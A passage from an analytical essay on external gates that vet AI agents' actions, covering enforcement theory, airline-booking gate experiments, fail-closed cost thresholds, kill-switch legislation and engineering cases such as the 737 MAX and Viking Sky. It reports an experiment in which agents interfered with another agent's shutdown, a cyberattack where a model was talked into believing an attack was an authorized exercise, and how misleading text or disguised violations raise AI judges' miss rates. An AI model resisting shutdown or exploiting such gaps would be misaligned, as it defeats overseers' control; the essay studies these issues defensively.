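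Leaks of secrets are hard to detect for another reason. Suppose the agent answers emails within a minute if a customer is in debt and after an hour if not. No single reply looks wrong, but someone who knows the pattern can learn who is in debt. To detect the leak, a monitor would have to compare what the agent did with what it would have done for other customers, but it sees only one run. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as no messages after the agent reads a customer's account. That would stop this leak but also block many legitimate replies.

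Schneider noticed that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces any looser one, and that the strictest rule permits nothing. A gate that blocked every action would therefore satisfy every "never" rule.

### Soundness, transparency and fallible judges

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, July 2026) sets out a theory that holds a gate to two standards. The gate receives the actions that have already taken effect, the proposed action, and any scores AI judges have given that proposal. It then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another. Ray calls a gate **sound** if the actions that take effect never break the rule it enforces, whatever the agent proposes. A gate is **transparent** if it never blocks or changes anything in a series of proposals that already complies with the rule.

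If a rule limits each customer to $200 in refunds a day, a gate that blocks every refund is sound but not transparent, and a gate that passes every refund is the reverse. A gate that keeps a daily total for each customer and blocks only refunds that would push the total over $200 is both sound and transparent.

Ray first assumes that the gate's information is always correct. A gate can then be both sound and transparent if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory can track whether the actions so far comply with it. No gate can be both for the rule "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." If the gate allows the payment, it can't take the money back if no confirmation comes. If it blocks the payment, it may disrupt a series of actions that would have complied. A monitor that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived would enforce this rule,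 but Ray's gates must decide on each action as it comes up. Letting them substitute actions doesn't help with such rules.

Anderson wanted people to be able to analyse a gate completely. Ray proves that the gate's rules can make this impossible, however small its code is. If rules can use two counters that go up and down, and can check whether each is at zero, no program can determine for every set of rules whether those rules ever block anything. A more limited rule language avoids this problem by only letting counters go up and having each rule compare one counter with a fixed number. Such rules are enough for daily caps and for a ban on messages after a user withdraws permission.

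Many useful rules need judgement, though. An AI judge enforcing "never email personal data to an unapproved address" has to decide what counts as personal data, and it will sometimes be wrong. Making it stricter reduces missed violations but blocks more legitimate emails. For any tolerated rate of misses, there is a minimum rate of false blocks that no combination of judges using the same information can beat. This result assumes that blocking doesn't affect which cases reach the judge.

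Misses accumulate over a long task. If a judge misses a fraction β of violations and the agent makes H independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − β)^H. For a judge that misses only 1% of violations, that chance is about 63% over 100 attempts.

Ray also shows how to set a judge's threshold so that the average risk of a violation in a task stays below a target δ. The owner tunes the judge on known violations until its miss rate is at most δ/H at each step, where H is the number of steps in the task. For a 5% risk over 10 steps, the miss rate can be at most 0.5% per step. The guarantee holds only if later violations resemble the ones used for tuning, and an attacker has reason to make them differ. If disguising a violation can raise the miss rate by up to η at each step, the limit on the risk rises to δ + Hη. With η at two percentage points, the 5% limit becomes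 25%.

The guarantee can also be useless. When Ray tuned 23 judges for a 5% miss rate on a small set of test instructions, all of them blocked everything. In a separate test, one short misleading addition to the text the judges saw raised the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points.

Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. Ray describes two agents that behave identically without a gate, but after a block, one stops safely and the other attempts a new violation. An owner can't tell which is which from records of the agents running without a gate, so those records can't be used to predict how well the gate would work. An owner with a complete model of how the agent responds to blocks could calculate the best policy, but Ray had such a model only for a two-step example.

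He therefore ran an agent 949 times with each gate and 949 times without one, on tasks in which attackers tried to slip it instructions. Without a gate, 4.7% of the attacks succeeded. A strict gate cut this to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls, and the agent completed 18.0% of its tasks instead of 25.4%. A lighter gate blocked 12% of calls, and 3.2% of attacks succeeded, a drop that could have been due to chance. In a smaller set of paired runs, the strict gate stopped 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with the gate in place.

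### Airline bookings with and without gates

Gates look better when a database can settle whether an action is allowed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested this in a simulated airline's customer service department. The agent was given the company's written policy, but its tools did not enforce it. For example, the cancellation tool would cancel a ticket even when policy forbade it, and would report no error. In 78% of the failures of gpt-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, the booking records ended up wrong without any tool raising an error.

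Reddy and colleagues added four gates, none of which contained any AI. Before a tool changed a booking, the gates read the airline's records and checked the following rules:

- The booking must be eligible for cancellation.
- Baggage charges must match the passenger's allowance.
- The number of passengers must stay the same.
- The agent must have read a record before changing it.

A blocked agent received the reason and could try something else. The gates failed open if they crashed.

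| Test | Runs in each condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Airline, gpt-4o-mini, repeated | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| Airline, gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Retail, tools that enforce policy | 64 | 62.5% | 57.8% |
| General tool-use benchmark | 200 | 52.5% | 51.0% |

The repeat used the same 50 tasks with different random seeds, so it shows that the improvement wasn't just luck in one run, but not that it would carry over to other tasks. The gates blocked at least one call in 83 of the first 250 runs with gpt-4o-mini, and in 43 of 250 with gpt-5.2, a much stronger OpenAI model. The stronger model seems to attempt fewer forbidden changes, though still many. The improvement with gpt-5.2 is less certain, because nobody repeated that test and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

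The last two rows are negative controls, where Reddy and colleagues expected little benefit. The retail tools already refused forbidden changes, so the gates mostly duplicated those checks. One gate also had a coding error that made it block some corrected requests the tools would have accepted. On the general benchmark, the gate never blocked anything, and the small difference was within normal variation.

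Both gates were deterministic, but only the cancellation gate was accurate. It produced nearly all the benefit, and its 161 blocks across the pooled runs were all correct. Only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 blocks were correct.

Reddy and colleagues did not report how often an agent recovered after a block, but their figures imply that gpt-4o-mini failed in at least 40 (48%) of the 83 runs where a gate blocked something. Across all 130 runs of the 26 tasks with a block, it succeeded only 43 times, up from 18 without gates, so at most 43 of the blocked runs succeeded. Some of the blocked runs may have failed for unrelated reasons. In one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five times. With gpt-5.2, the success rate on tasks where a gate acted was 66.7%, double the rate without gates.

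The experiment did not compare the gates with an obvious alternative, repeating the four rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions. The explanation given with each refusal may also account for part of the improvement. The same team wrote the gates and tested them on one set of tasks, so the gates may merely fit those tasks, although the cancellation gate's 161 correct blocks make that less likely.

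### Harmless steps that add up

Suppose a thief posing as a customer asks the retailer's agent to change the delivery address on an account. An hour later, the thief reports a broken camera and asks for a replacement. Customers make both requests every day, so a gate that checks each action separately approves both, and the thief gets a camera.

In the Modern War Institute article, Burak Oktenli, who also designed the rover, describes a military version in which an autonomous system moves somewhere, scans something and opens something. Each step looks permissible, but the sequence causes harm. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges the same gap and adds that limits on the details of each action narrow it but don't close it.

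A gate can catch some of these sequences. "Never send a replacement to an address that changed in the past week" is a safety property, and to enforce it the gate only has to store recent address changes. A daily cap like Ray's would catch a long series of small refunds to one person. But somebody has to think of the dangerous combination in advance, and the gate has to monitor both steps. If one gate covers the customer database and another covers the warehouse, neither has the full history unless they share their records.

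Das allows for running totals, such as how many tool calls an agent has made or how many times agents have passed a job to one another. Those might stop a runaway agent, but they would do little to stop a thief who needs only two steps.

### Permitted actions based on false information

The delivery drone's gate might allow the drone to descend wherever the map shows a clear landing spot. The map was correct last week, but this morning a trader set up a stall on one of those spots. The command to descend there has the right format, the speed is below the limit, and the location is on the approved list, so the gate passes the command and the drone comes down on the stall.

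Gates are much better at handling lies told to the agent, if they have their own records. In one airline task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that policy forbids. With gates, the agent handled the request correctly in all 16 runs, while versions without gates did so at most once in 16. The cancellation gate checked the booking record and did not use the customer's story. It would still have used the booking record if that had been false.

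Oktenli gives a more serious example from November 2025, when an AI developer disclosed a cyberattack on about thirty organizations. The attackers had convinced the developer's model that it was carrying out an authorized defensive exercise. Persuasion could not have changed the rules of the external check he favours, but a real defensive exercise also involves scanning networks and testing passwords. If the owner had put those actions on the permitted list without restricting the targets, the check would have approved them for the attackers too.

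Hardware helps only a little with false information. A signature can show which sensor produced a reading and that nobody has altered it since, but the reading may still be wrong, for example because the sensor had mud on its lens.

### The claim that survives

No gate is impossible to bypass in general, but a narrower claim can be true. The retailer might be able to say that its payment service will not pay a refund above $200 unless the device has approved that exact refund. This holds only if the service rejects every unsigned instruction, the key stays in the device, and the code that compares the amount with the limit is correct. An engineer can check each of these conditions. The claim does not cover store credit, a refund for a camera that was never broken, or a customer who deserves a refund and never gets one.

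A gate can guarantee that listed actions will not take effect in violation of its rules on the routes it covers. Bhattarai and Vu call this an authorization guarantee rather than a guarantee about the model's behavior, because the model may still propose forbidden actions. When a rule depends on an AI judge, even the authorization guarantee becomes probabilistic. Ray wants anyone reporting on such a gate to state what rules it can express, which data it trusts, how often it misses violations and blocks legitimate actions, and whether the agent can tell that it has been blocked. A buyer should also ask for a list of the routes the gate covers.

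## Why should failure mean inaction?

Most of the gates described so far fail closed when they cannot reach a decision. Burak Oktenli, who designed the rover, defends that choice in his Modern War Institute article. He writes about weapons, but most of his reasoning applies to a refund too.

### Oktenli's argument

The argument starts from speed:

1. An autonomous system can finish an action before a person can review it.
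2. If the system acts unless somebody objects, it will finish some actions before anybody can object.
3. A system that acts before anybody could have stopped it acts without authority, even if a supervisor was watching the screen.
4. A commander answers for what the system does, so no high-stakes action should take effect without the commander's authority.

Oktenli concludes that the system should hold a high-stakes action for a limited time and abort it if approval hasn't arrived by then. US defence policy already calls for human judgement over the use of force, but he points out that the policy provides no mechanism to guarantee it.

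The claims about speed are hard to dispute. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute while its staff looked for the fault. The claim about authority is weaker, because people often give authority in advance. A retailer that lets its agent pay any refund under $200 has authorized those refunds, even if nobody reviews them until the end of the month.

Oktenli accepts this in practice. He would let a military system collect more sensor data or change position on its own, since little is at stake and the system can reverse the step, but he would require a person's approval before a munition strikes near protected civilian infrastructure. He doesn't want to slow every action to human speed, which would give an advantage to an opponent who doesn't slow down. His argument therefore covers only actions too serious for a standing permission, and somebody still has to decide which actions those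 are.

If a ship's defences wait for an approval that never comes and a missile hits the ship, the commander is accountable for that too. Oktenli gives good reasons for a person to make the decision, but he needs a further argument to show that doing nothing is the lesser mistake when nobody makes it.

### Why a wrongly blocked action may be the better mistake

Blocking an action usually leaves the option of allowing it later, while letting it through removes the option of blocking it. A retailer can pay a blocked refund the next morning, but it may never recover a deleted customer database. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies stop dangerous machines, lists six places where an operator can halt a running AI agent, from the model itself to the power supply. Halting the agent at any of them doesn't recall a message it has already sent or a payment it has already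 made.

Waiting can also remove options. An auction may close before the gate approves a bid, and a military target may move out of range while the system waits for approval.

Requiring approval also makes it easier to say who was responsible. If a manager must approve every large refund, each one that goes out has a manager's name against it. When refunds go out unless somebody objects, nobody can tell from the records whether the managers checked and were satisfied or never looked.

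Perez describes the case of a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026. His shirt caught and tightened around his throat. Riders looked at him but passed by for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. A machine that needs continuing approval, like the lawnmower with its lever, doesn't depend on a bystander to stop it. But an escalator that ran only while somebody held a lever would be nearly useless.

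AI agents may also resist a stop order. The Financial Express reported an experiment by Knecht, Schaller and colleagues that tested whether one AI agent would interfere with another's shutdown. Across 17 models, agents interfered in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs. Telling the agents not to interfere made interference less common but didn't eliminate it. The experiment took place in a controlled environment, so it doesn't show how often agents would interfere in a business. A gate that blocks by default avoids this problem because it needs no stop order.

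Inaction is also easier to test. An engineer can cut the gate's power, disconnect it from the network or let an approval expire, and see whether anything gets through. An auditor can compare payments with approvals and investigate any payment without a match. To justify failing open, the engineer would need evidence that the agent behaves well whenever the gate might fail, including when an attacker has caused the failure.

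But these tests cover only the gate, not what the drone does when its commands stop.

### A threshold for blocking

Suppose the gate has failed and cannot check an incoming action. To compare the two possible mistakes, let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *H* the harm if a wrong action takes effect, and *D* the loss if the gate blocks a right one.

Letting the action through costs *pH* on average, because it does harm only when the action is wrong. Blocking costs (1 − *p*)*D* on average, because it causes a loss only when the action is right. Blocking is the better choice when

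*pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*, which is the same as *p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*).

In the $500 refund example, suppose a wrong refund costs the retailer $500, and withholding a valid one until morning costs $2 in the customer's goodwill and a clerk's time. Blocking unchecked refunds then costs less on average if more than 2/502 of them, or about 0.4%, are wrong, so the gate should fail closed above that rate. If 1% are wrong, letting them through costs an average of $5 each and blocking them costs $1.98.

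For the drone, again with invented figures, a wrong motor command makes it clip a building, which costs $5,000. If the gate blocks the commands, the drone falls into the street, which costs $20,000. The threshold is 20,000/25,000, or 80%, so the designer should let unchecked commands through unless more than 80% of them are wrong.

The formula still understates the cost of blocking in the drone's case, because it assumes that blocking a wrong action costs nothing. That holds for a wrong refund, since the money stays in the account, but the drone falls whether the blocked commands were right or wrong. If blocking always costs $20,000, it is the better choice only when *p* × $5,000 is more than $20,000, which would require a probability above 1.

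A designer also has to estimate *p* as the chance of a wrong action while the gate is down, which may be much higher than on an ordinary day. If a thief disabled the gate, most of the refund requests that arrive next may be the thief's. That is a strong reason to fail closed with refunds, especially if the retailer can't tell a fault from an attack.

Reversibility changes *H*. If the bank can recover 80% of the money from wrong refunds, the average harm falls from $500 to $100, and the threshold rises from 0.4% to about 2%. The formula therefore already accounts for irreversibility, and a designer shouldn't count it again.

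The loss from withholding an action depends on how long the gate withholds it. In the table below, delaying the refund costs the retailer 20 cents for every hour a customer with a valid claim waits, so a ten-hour overnight delay costs $2. The drone distances ignore air resistance, and all the dollar figures are invented.

| Action | Length of hold | What has happened by then | *D* | Threshold for blocking |
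|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 10 minutes | The customer hasn't noticed | $0.03 | 0.007% |
| Refund | 10 hours | The customer has waited overnight | $2 | 0.4% |
| Refund | 2 weeks | The customer has complained several times | $67 | 12% |
| Motor commands | 0.1 seconds | The drone has dropped 5 centimetres | $5 | 0.1% |
| Motor commands | 1 second | The drone has dropped 5 metres | $2,000 | 29% |
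| Motor commands | 3.5 seconds | The drone has hit the street | $20,000 | 80% |

Real losses probably rise less smoothly. A customer may wait patiently for three days and then take all future business elsewhere.

Holding a refund for ten minutes or a motor command for a tenth of a second does little harm, but a hold is only useful if it leaves enough time to check the action. A manager can check a refund in ten minutes, but a tenth of a second is only long enough for an automatic check of a motor command.

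Oktenli's time limit makes sense for the same reason. If managers who answer at all nearly always do so within ten minutes, holding the refund for another hour adds to the loss and rarely brings an approval. But the loss can continue after an abort. The customer can ask for the refund again tomorrow, and *D* keeps growing until somebody pays it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best real-world case for inaction is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing fitted it with larger engines, placed further forward, which tended to lift the nose when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle at which the wings met the air, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.

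On October 29, 2018, the sensor that MCAS was using on a Lion Air flight gave readings about 21 degrees too high. The software pushed the nose down and the pilots brought it back up more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died. Three days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the 737 MAX, acting, Perez notes, on preliminary evidence.

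The FAA approved a redesign in November 2020. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors. If they differ by more than a set amount, which Boeing gave as 5.5 degrees, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight and the pilots get a warning. When the sensors agree, MCAS can act only once each time the angle rises too far, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the controls.

The formula shows why this is sensible. If two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong. The software can't determine which, so a command to push the nose down has roughly a one-in-two chance of relying on the wrong sensor. A wrong command may cause a crash. Withholding a right one does little harm, because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS, although it handles less well with the nose very high. The threshold is therefore far below a half, and MCAS should not act.

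But the MCAS redesign switches off only one function, and trained pilots keep flying the aircraft. The delivery drone has no pilot on board, and a closed gate would switch off the function that keeps it in the air. MCAS is therefore good evidence for withholding an optional action when the data behind it are doubtful, but not for cutting off commands that a machine needs.

A gate that checked only whether MCAS had permission to move the tail, and whether its commands were in the right format, would have allowed all the fatal commands. The software was doing what Boeing had designed it to do. Boeing had to give it a second source of information and a rule for what to do when the two sources disagreed.

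### What counts as doing nothing?

For a payment, doing nothing clearly means that no money moves. For the drone, it could mean several things. While withholding the new command, the gate could cut power to the motors, which would drop the drone. It could keep repeating the last command it approved, which may fly the drone into a wall. Or it could tell the motors to hold the drone where it is, which is itself an action.

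AI safety researchers ran into the same difficulty when they looked for ways to discourage an AI agent from causing side effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) considered penalizing an agent for changes to the world that would not have happened if it had been passive. The paper noted that passivity is hard to define, because an agent that suddenly stops, such as a robot carrying a heavy box, may cause a good deal of change.

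*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares several versions of "doing nothing". One is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. Suppose an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a side effect and is penalized. The agent can collect its reward and then avoid the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

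They therefore preferred to compare each action with doing nothing from the present moment. That removes the reason to put the vase back, but it causes a problem on a winding road, where a car crashes if its driving software does nothing at a bend. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee over the seats hardly counts as a side effect, so the penalty no longer discourages it. Following the road would be a better comparison, but such a default is hard to define for every task.

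In this research on designing incentives, inaction is only a point of comparison. A gate that fails closed actually makes the system inactive, so the definition of inaction matters more.

The refund agent can have this problem too. Suppose a customer with a broken camera asks for a replacement, then decides to get a refund instead. The agent cancels the replacement, and the gate fails before the refund goes through. No wrong action has taken effect, but the customer has neither a working camera nor a refund. The retailer would have done better to treat the two steps as one, so that the gate's failure blocked both.

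People who favour failing closed can reasonably reply that Krakovna and colleagues wanted a definition that would work for any task, whereas the designer of a gate needs one for a particular machine. An engineer who knows that the machine is a payment service, or a drone, can work out what it will do when instructions stop. They can also reply that the formula doesn't assume inaction is harmless, since any harm from it belongs in *D* or in the extra harm from blocking a wrong action.

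Amodei and colleagues suggested replacing inaction with a policy that people already know to be safe, even if it isn't the best one. For the drone, that might be a slow descent to an empty car park. But something then has to keep sending commands to the motors, so the designer has chosen a fallback controller over inaction.

The replies work less well for a general-purpose agent. If one agent pays refunds, edits files and orders stock, the designer has to estimate the loss from blocking each kind of action at each stage of each job. A designer who blocks everything without making these estimates is assuming that the losses are small.

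### Laws and official guidance

Governments have mostly asked for less than Oktenli wants. Their texts usually require that someone be able to stop an AI system, but few specify what should happen when nobody does.

The US Department of Defense comes closest to his rule, in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. Under the January 2023 version of the directive, such a weapon on an unmanned platform must not select and attack new targets by itself if communications degrade or fail. The directive also requires weapons to complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must end the attack or get further input from the operator. Neither rule requires an aircraft to stop flying, and the rule on lost communications doesn't forbid an attack on a target the operator selected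 before the link broke.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to build them so that a human overseer can interrupt them, for instance with a stop button, and bring them to "a halt in a safe state". That wording at least implies that a halt and a safe state are different things. But Perez points out that the Act neither defines a safe state nor explains how to reach one, and that no public authority has the power to press the button.

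Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contained any binding requirement about stopping. Three of these, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, cover systems already running. South Korea lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Vietnam requires developers and providers to respond to a serious incident with measures that can include suspending the system.

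The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice on AI agents on August 20, 2026. The advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, is that organizations should be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by cutting an agent's access to the network and to its model. The centre also recommends refusing network connections by default where possible, which applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle to an agent's network access. It is still working on formal guidance to replace this advice.

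Many organizations would have trouble halting a running AI agent. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reported that 79% of the 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by the software company Kiteworks had no tested way to shut one down in real time.

The United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems, and its government used export controls when it forced a stop in June 2026. According to Perez, the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two of its models. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so in effect it failed closed, withdrawing the models from everyone, including American users whom the order didn't mention. It restored access in stages and finished on July 1.

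Several members of Congress have proposed a more direct power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would apply to companies with expensive AI systems and large revenues from them. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users and shut it down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. Serious incidents would include cases where a system's unintended behaviour kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, or where a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.

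Under the bill, the secretary would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to move work that depends on the AI to a backup system or an earlier version. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider a shutdown order, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail and the system would stay off.

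Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on November 26 that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January, or he would have to reintroduce it. The article also noted that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and that the Hugging Face breach began in a test of an unreleased model. The power the bill would create might therefore not have applied to the breach that prompted it.

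Two other proposals differ mainly in who would do the stopping:

- Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the switch with the companies. He tried to fast-track it on September 16, but Senator Rand Paul objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul worried that such a broad requirement could reach medical software that analyses prescriptions.
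- The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Neither has become law. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, said it was unclear what the party would do about AI.

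California doesn't yet require a kill switch for AI, but it has moved closer to doing so. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. On September 18, 2026, he ordered a panel of experts to consider a kill switch for advanced AI systems (The Indian Express, 2026). The order calls for recommendations on emergency shutdowns and for continuing independent checks that they work (Financial Express). Five days later, Newsom's office named four people to advise the state.

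Nearly all these texts concern kill switches, so they are not endorsements of failing closed. A company could comply with Lieu's bill and still let every unchecked action through until somebody ordered a stop.

### How often anyone stops an AI system

Perez also studied what happens when stopping an AI system depends on somebody stepping in. He took 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses involving AI, and had two AI models from rival companies classify each one separately. Removing the cases where AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213. In 972 of these, or 80%, nobody and nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop.

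By Perez's figures, no stop was available in 632 of the 972 cases, although one would have been possible. In the other 340, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't, as with the escalator. Some press reports have nonetheless described all 972 as lacking a usable stop. Of the 241 systems that did stop, only 32 did so because of an internal technical cutoff. Companies, regulators, courts or infrastructure providers stopped the rest.

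The 80% figure is less alarming than it looks, because a catalogue of things that went wrong is bound to contain few successful stops. A stop that prevents the harm seldom makes the news. The classification also involved a lot of judgement. The two models agreed about 80% of the time on whether and how a system stopped, but only about 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible. Perez checked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, most of them difficult, and changed the answer in five.

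Most of the incidents also have little to do with gates on actions, because the database is full of deepfakes, misinformation and biased classifications. In 506 of the 632 cases where a stop was missing, Perez traced the problem to a lack of legal authority. That result depends heavily on his decision to treat harmful AI-generated content as a legal problem.

Perez found 120 incidents involving AI systems that act by themselves over several steps. Someone or something stopped the system in 32% of them, a higher rate than for other AI. Where a stop was missing, the gap was technical in 30 of 35 cases. In one of them, a security robot ran into a small child in a shopping mall and continued its patrol once the path was clear.

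These are the 30 cases where a hardware gate might have helped. Only six involved software agents like the retailer's. Fifteen involved vehicles and eight involved robots, and the designer of a moving machine has to know what will happen after it stops.

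## When is stopping itself dangerous?

A halt is safe only if the process stays harmless without control for as long as the halt lasts. A retailer can switch off its refund agent for a weekend because the money stays in the account. But if a halt cuts the motors of a delivery drone 60 metres up, the drone hits the ground in about three and a half seconds.

Whether a halt is safe depends on how long the process stays harmless once control stops (*T*) and how long a person or another controller takes to regain control (*R*). The halt is safe if *R* is shorter than *T*, or if the process would stay harmless indefinitely. *T* depends on the situation as much as on the machine. A ship can safely stop its engines for weeks in harbour and for hours in open sea, but perhaps for less than an hour when the wind is pushing it towards rocks.

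The condition can fail in three ways:

- **The process keeps moving.** A drone falls, a ship drifts, and some chemical reactions go on producing heat after the operator has shut the plant down. Physics sets *T*.
- **Someone depends on the service.** A hospital ventilator that has stopped is perfectly still, but the patient can't breathe. *T* is how long that person can do without it.
- **The handover comes too late.** The designer expects a person to take over, but that person first has to notice the halt and work out what has happened. *R* turns out longer than the designer assumed.

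Even the refund agent can fail the test. If a customer needs the $500 to pay rent on Friday, *T* ends on Friday.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Engineers have long deliberately designed how factory machines stop. The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarizes them from the European version, and the US standard NFPA 79 uses the same three, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*. The last two columns of the table below apply them to a robot arm carrying a heavy part and a legged robot.

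| Category | What happens | Loaded robot arm | Legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | Brakes clamp the joints wherever they are; the arm may swing off its path, and a gripper that needs power drops the part | Collapses |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then power goes off | Slows along its path, then the brakes clamp | Sits down, then switches off |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and power stays on | The motors hold the part still | Stands and keeps balancing |

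Category 1 seems better for the arm, but it takes longer. According to the *Product manual* for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, the motors slow the arm and the controller cuts their power after about one second. An arm moving at two metres a second travels another metre if it slows evenly to a stop over that second. A worker whose hand is in the way would want the power off at once, but one standing under the part would not.

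A category 2 stop leaves the power on and keeps the part in the air, but anyone who walks under it is relying on the motors and their software to hold it there. iTeh's *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the 2006 standard on emergency stops, lists only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, so the power must end up off.

A category 0 stop makes the drone fall. In a category 1 stop, the drone lands and then its power is cut. In a category 2 stop, it hovers, which it can do only until the battery runs out. Categories 1 and 2 both need motor commands, so a gate that blocks all motor commands leaves only category 0. To allow a category 1 stop, the designer has to let landing commands through the gate or give a fallback controller its own route to the motors.

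The categories describe how the machine stops, but not what happens next to the ship, aircraft or patient that depended on it.

### Viking Sky

On March 23, 2019, the cruise ship Viking Sky was carrying 1,374 people through a storm in Hustadvika, a notoriously dangerous stretch of the Norwegian coast. *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky, Hustadvika, Norway* (2024), by the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority (NSIA), reconstructs what happened almost minute by minute.

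The ship had four diesel engines that generated electricity for its propellers, but one was awaiting repair. Each engine was set to shut down automatically if the pressure of its lubricating oil stayed critically low for four seconds, because running without enough oil can wreck it. The delay was meant to prevent false stops when the pressure dipped briefly. Lloyd's Register, which approved the ship's design, requires this kind of shutdown.

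The oil in the tanks under the engines was low that day. As the ship pitched and rolled, the pipes that drew oil from the tanks sucked in air instead, and the oil pressure fell. At 1:45 p.m. two of the three engines shut down within seconds of each other. The ship slowed below 6 knots, so an automatic system retracted the stabilizers, the fins that reduce rolling, and the ship rolled harder. Engineers restarted one engine at 1:56 and put the stabilizers back out. Less than three minutes later, both running engines stopped, and the ship lost its propulsion and steering.

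The first shutdowns probably made the next ones more likely, because a ship with less power rolls more, and rolling makes air more likely to get into the oil pipes. Low oil and rough seas affected all the engines at once, so having several didn't protect the ship as it would have if only one had failed. NSIA thought the ship might have lost power even with the fourth engine running, if that engine's oil tank had also been low.

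The captain sent out a Mayday at 2:00. The crew dropped both anchors, which dragged along the seabed while the ship drifted towards the shore at about 4 knots. At 2:27 it passed over a rock 10 metres below the surface. The hull reached 6.5 metres below the waterline, and the waves were at least 4 metres high.

Both propeller motors were working again at 2:37, which makes *R* 39 minutes. By then the ship had come within its own length, 228 metres, of running aground. At 4 knots, it would have covered that distance in less than two minutes. The first helicopter arrived at about 3:00 and the first tug after 5:00, both too late if the engines had stayed off. Helicopters took about 18 hours to lift 460 passengers to safety. Nineteen passengers were injured, and nobody died.

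The shutdown protected the engines but put everyone on board at risk. Yet NSIA did not recommend removing it or lengthening its delay. Of its 14 recommendations, eight concern the design of the oil tanks and how much oil they should hold. The rest cover the sensors that measure the oil, the alarms in the engine control room, and better recordings for future investigators. NSIA mostly wanted to prevent the conditions that trigger a shutdown. Its simulations indicated that the accident would probably not have happened if the tanks had been filled to the highest level the engine maker recommended.

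In the Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident*, director general Knut Arild Hareide welcomed the investigation but declined to endorse some of its recommendations and conclusions.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447 was over the Atlantic, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board, when its speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air and measure the plane's speed.

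Disconnecting the autopilot protected the aircraft by keeping it from acting on false speeds. But the pilots then had to take over the flying, which they are already doing when MCAS switches off.

The captain had left the cockpit eight minutes earlier, so two copilots had to take over at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The flight controls had also switched to alternate law, a mode that gives pilots less automatic protection. The pilot at the controls destabilized the flight path with inputs that BEA judged inappropriate, and the crew did not connect the lost speed readings with the procedure for that problem. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was in a stall, with its wings meeting the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

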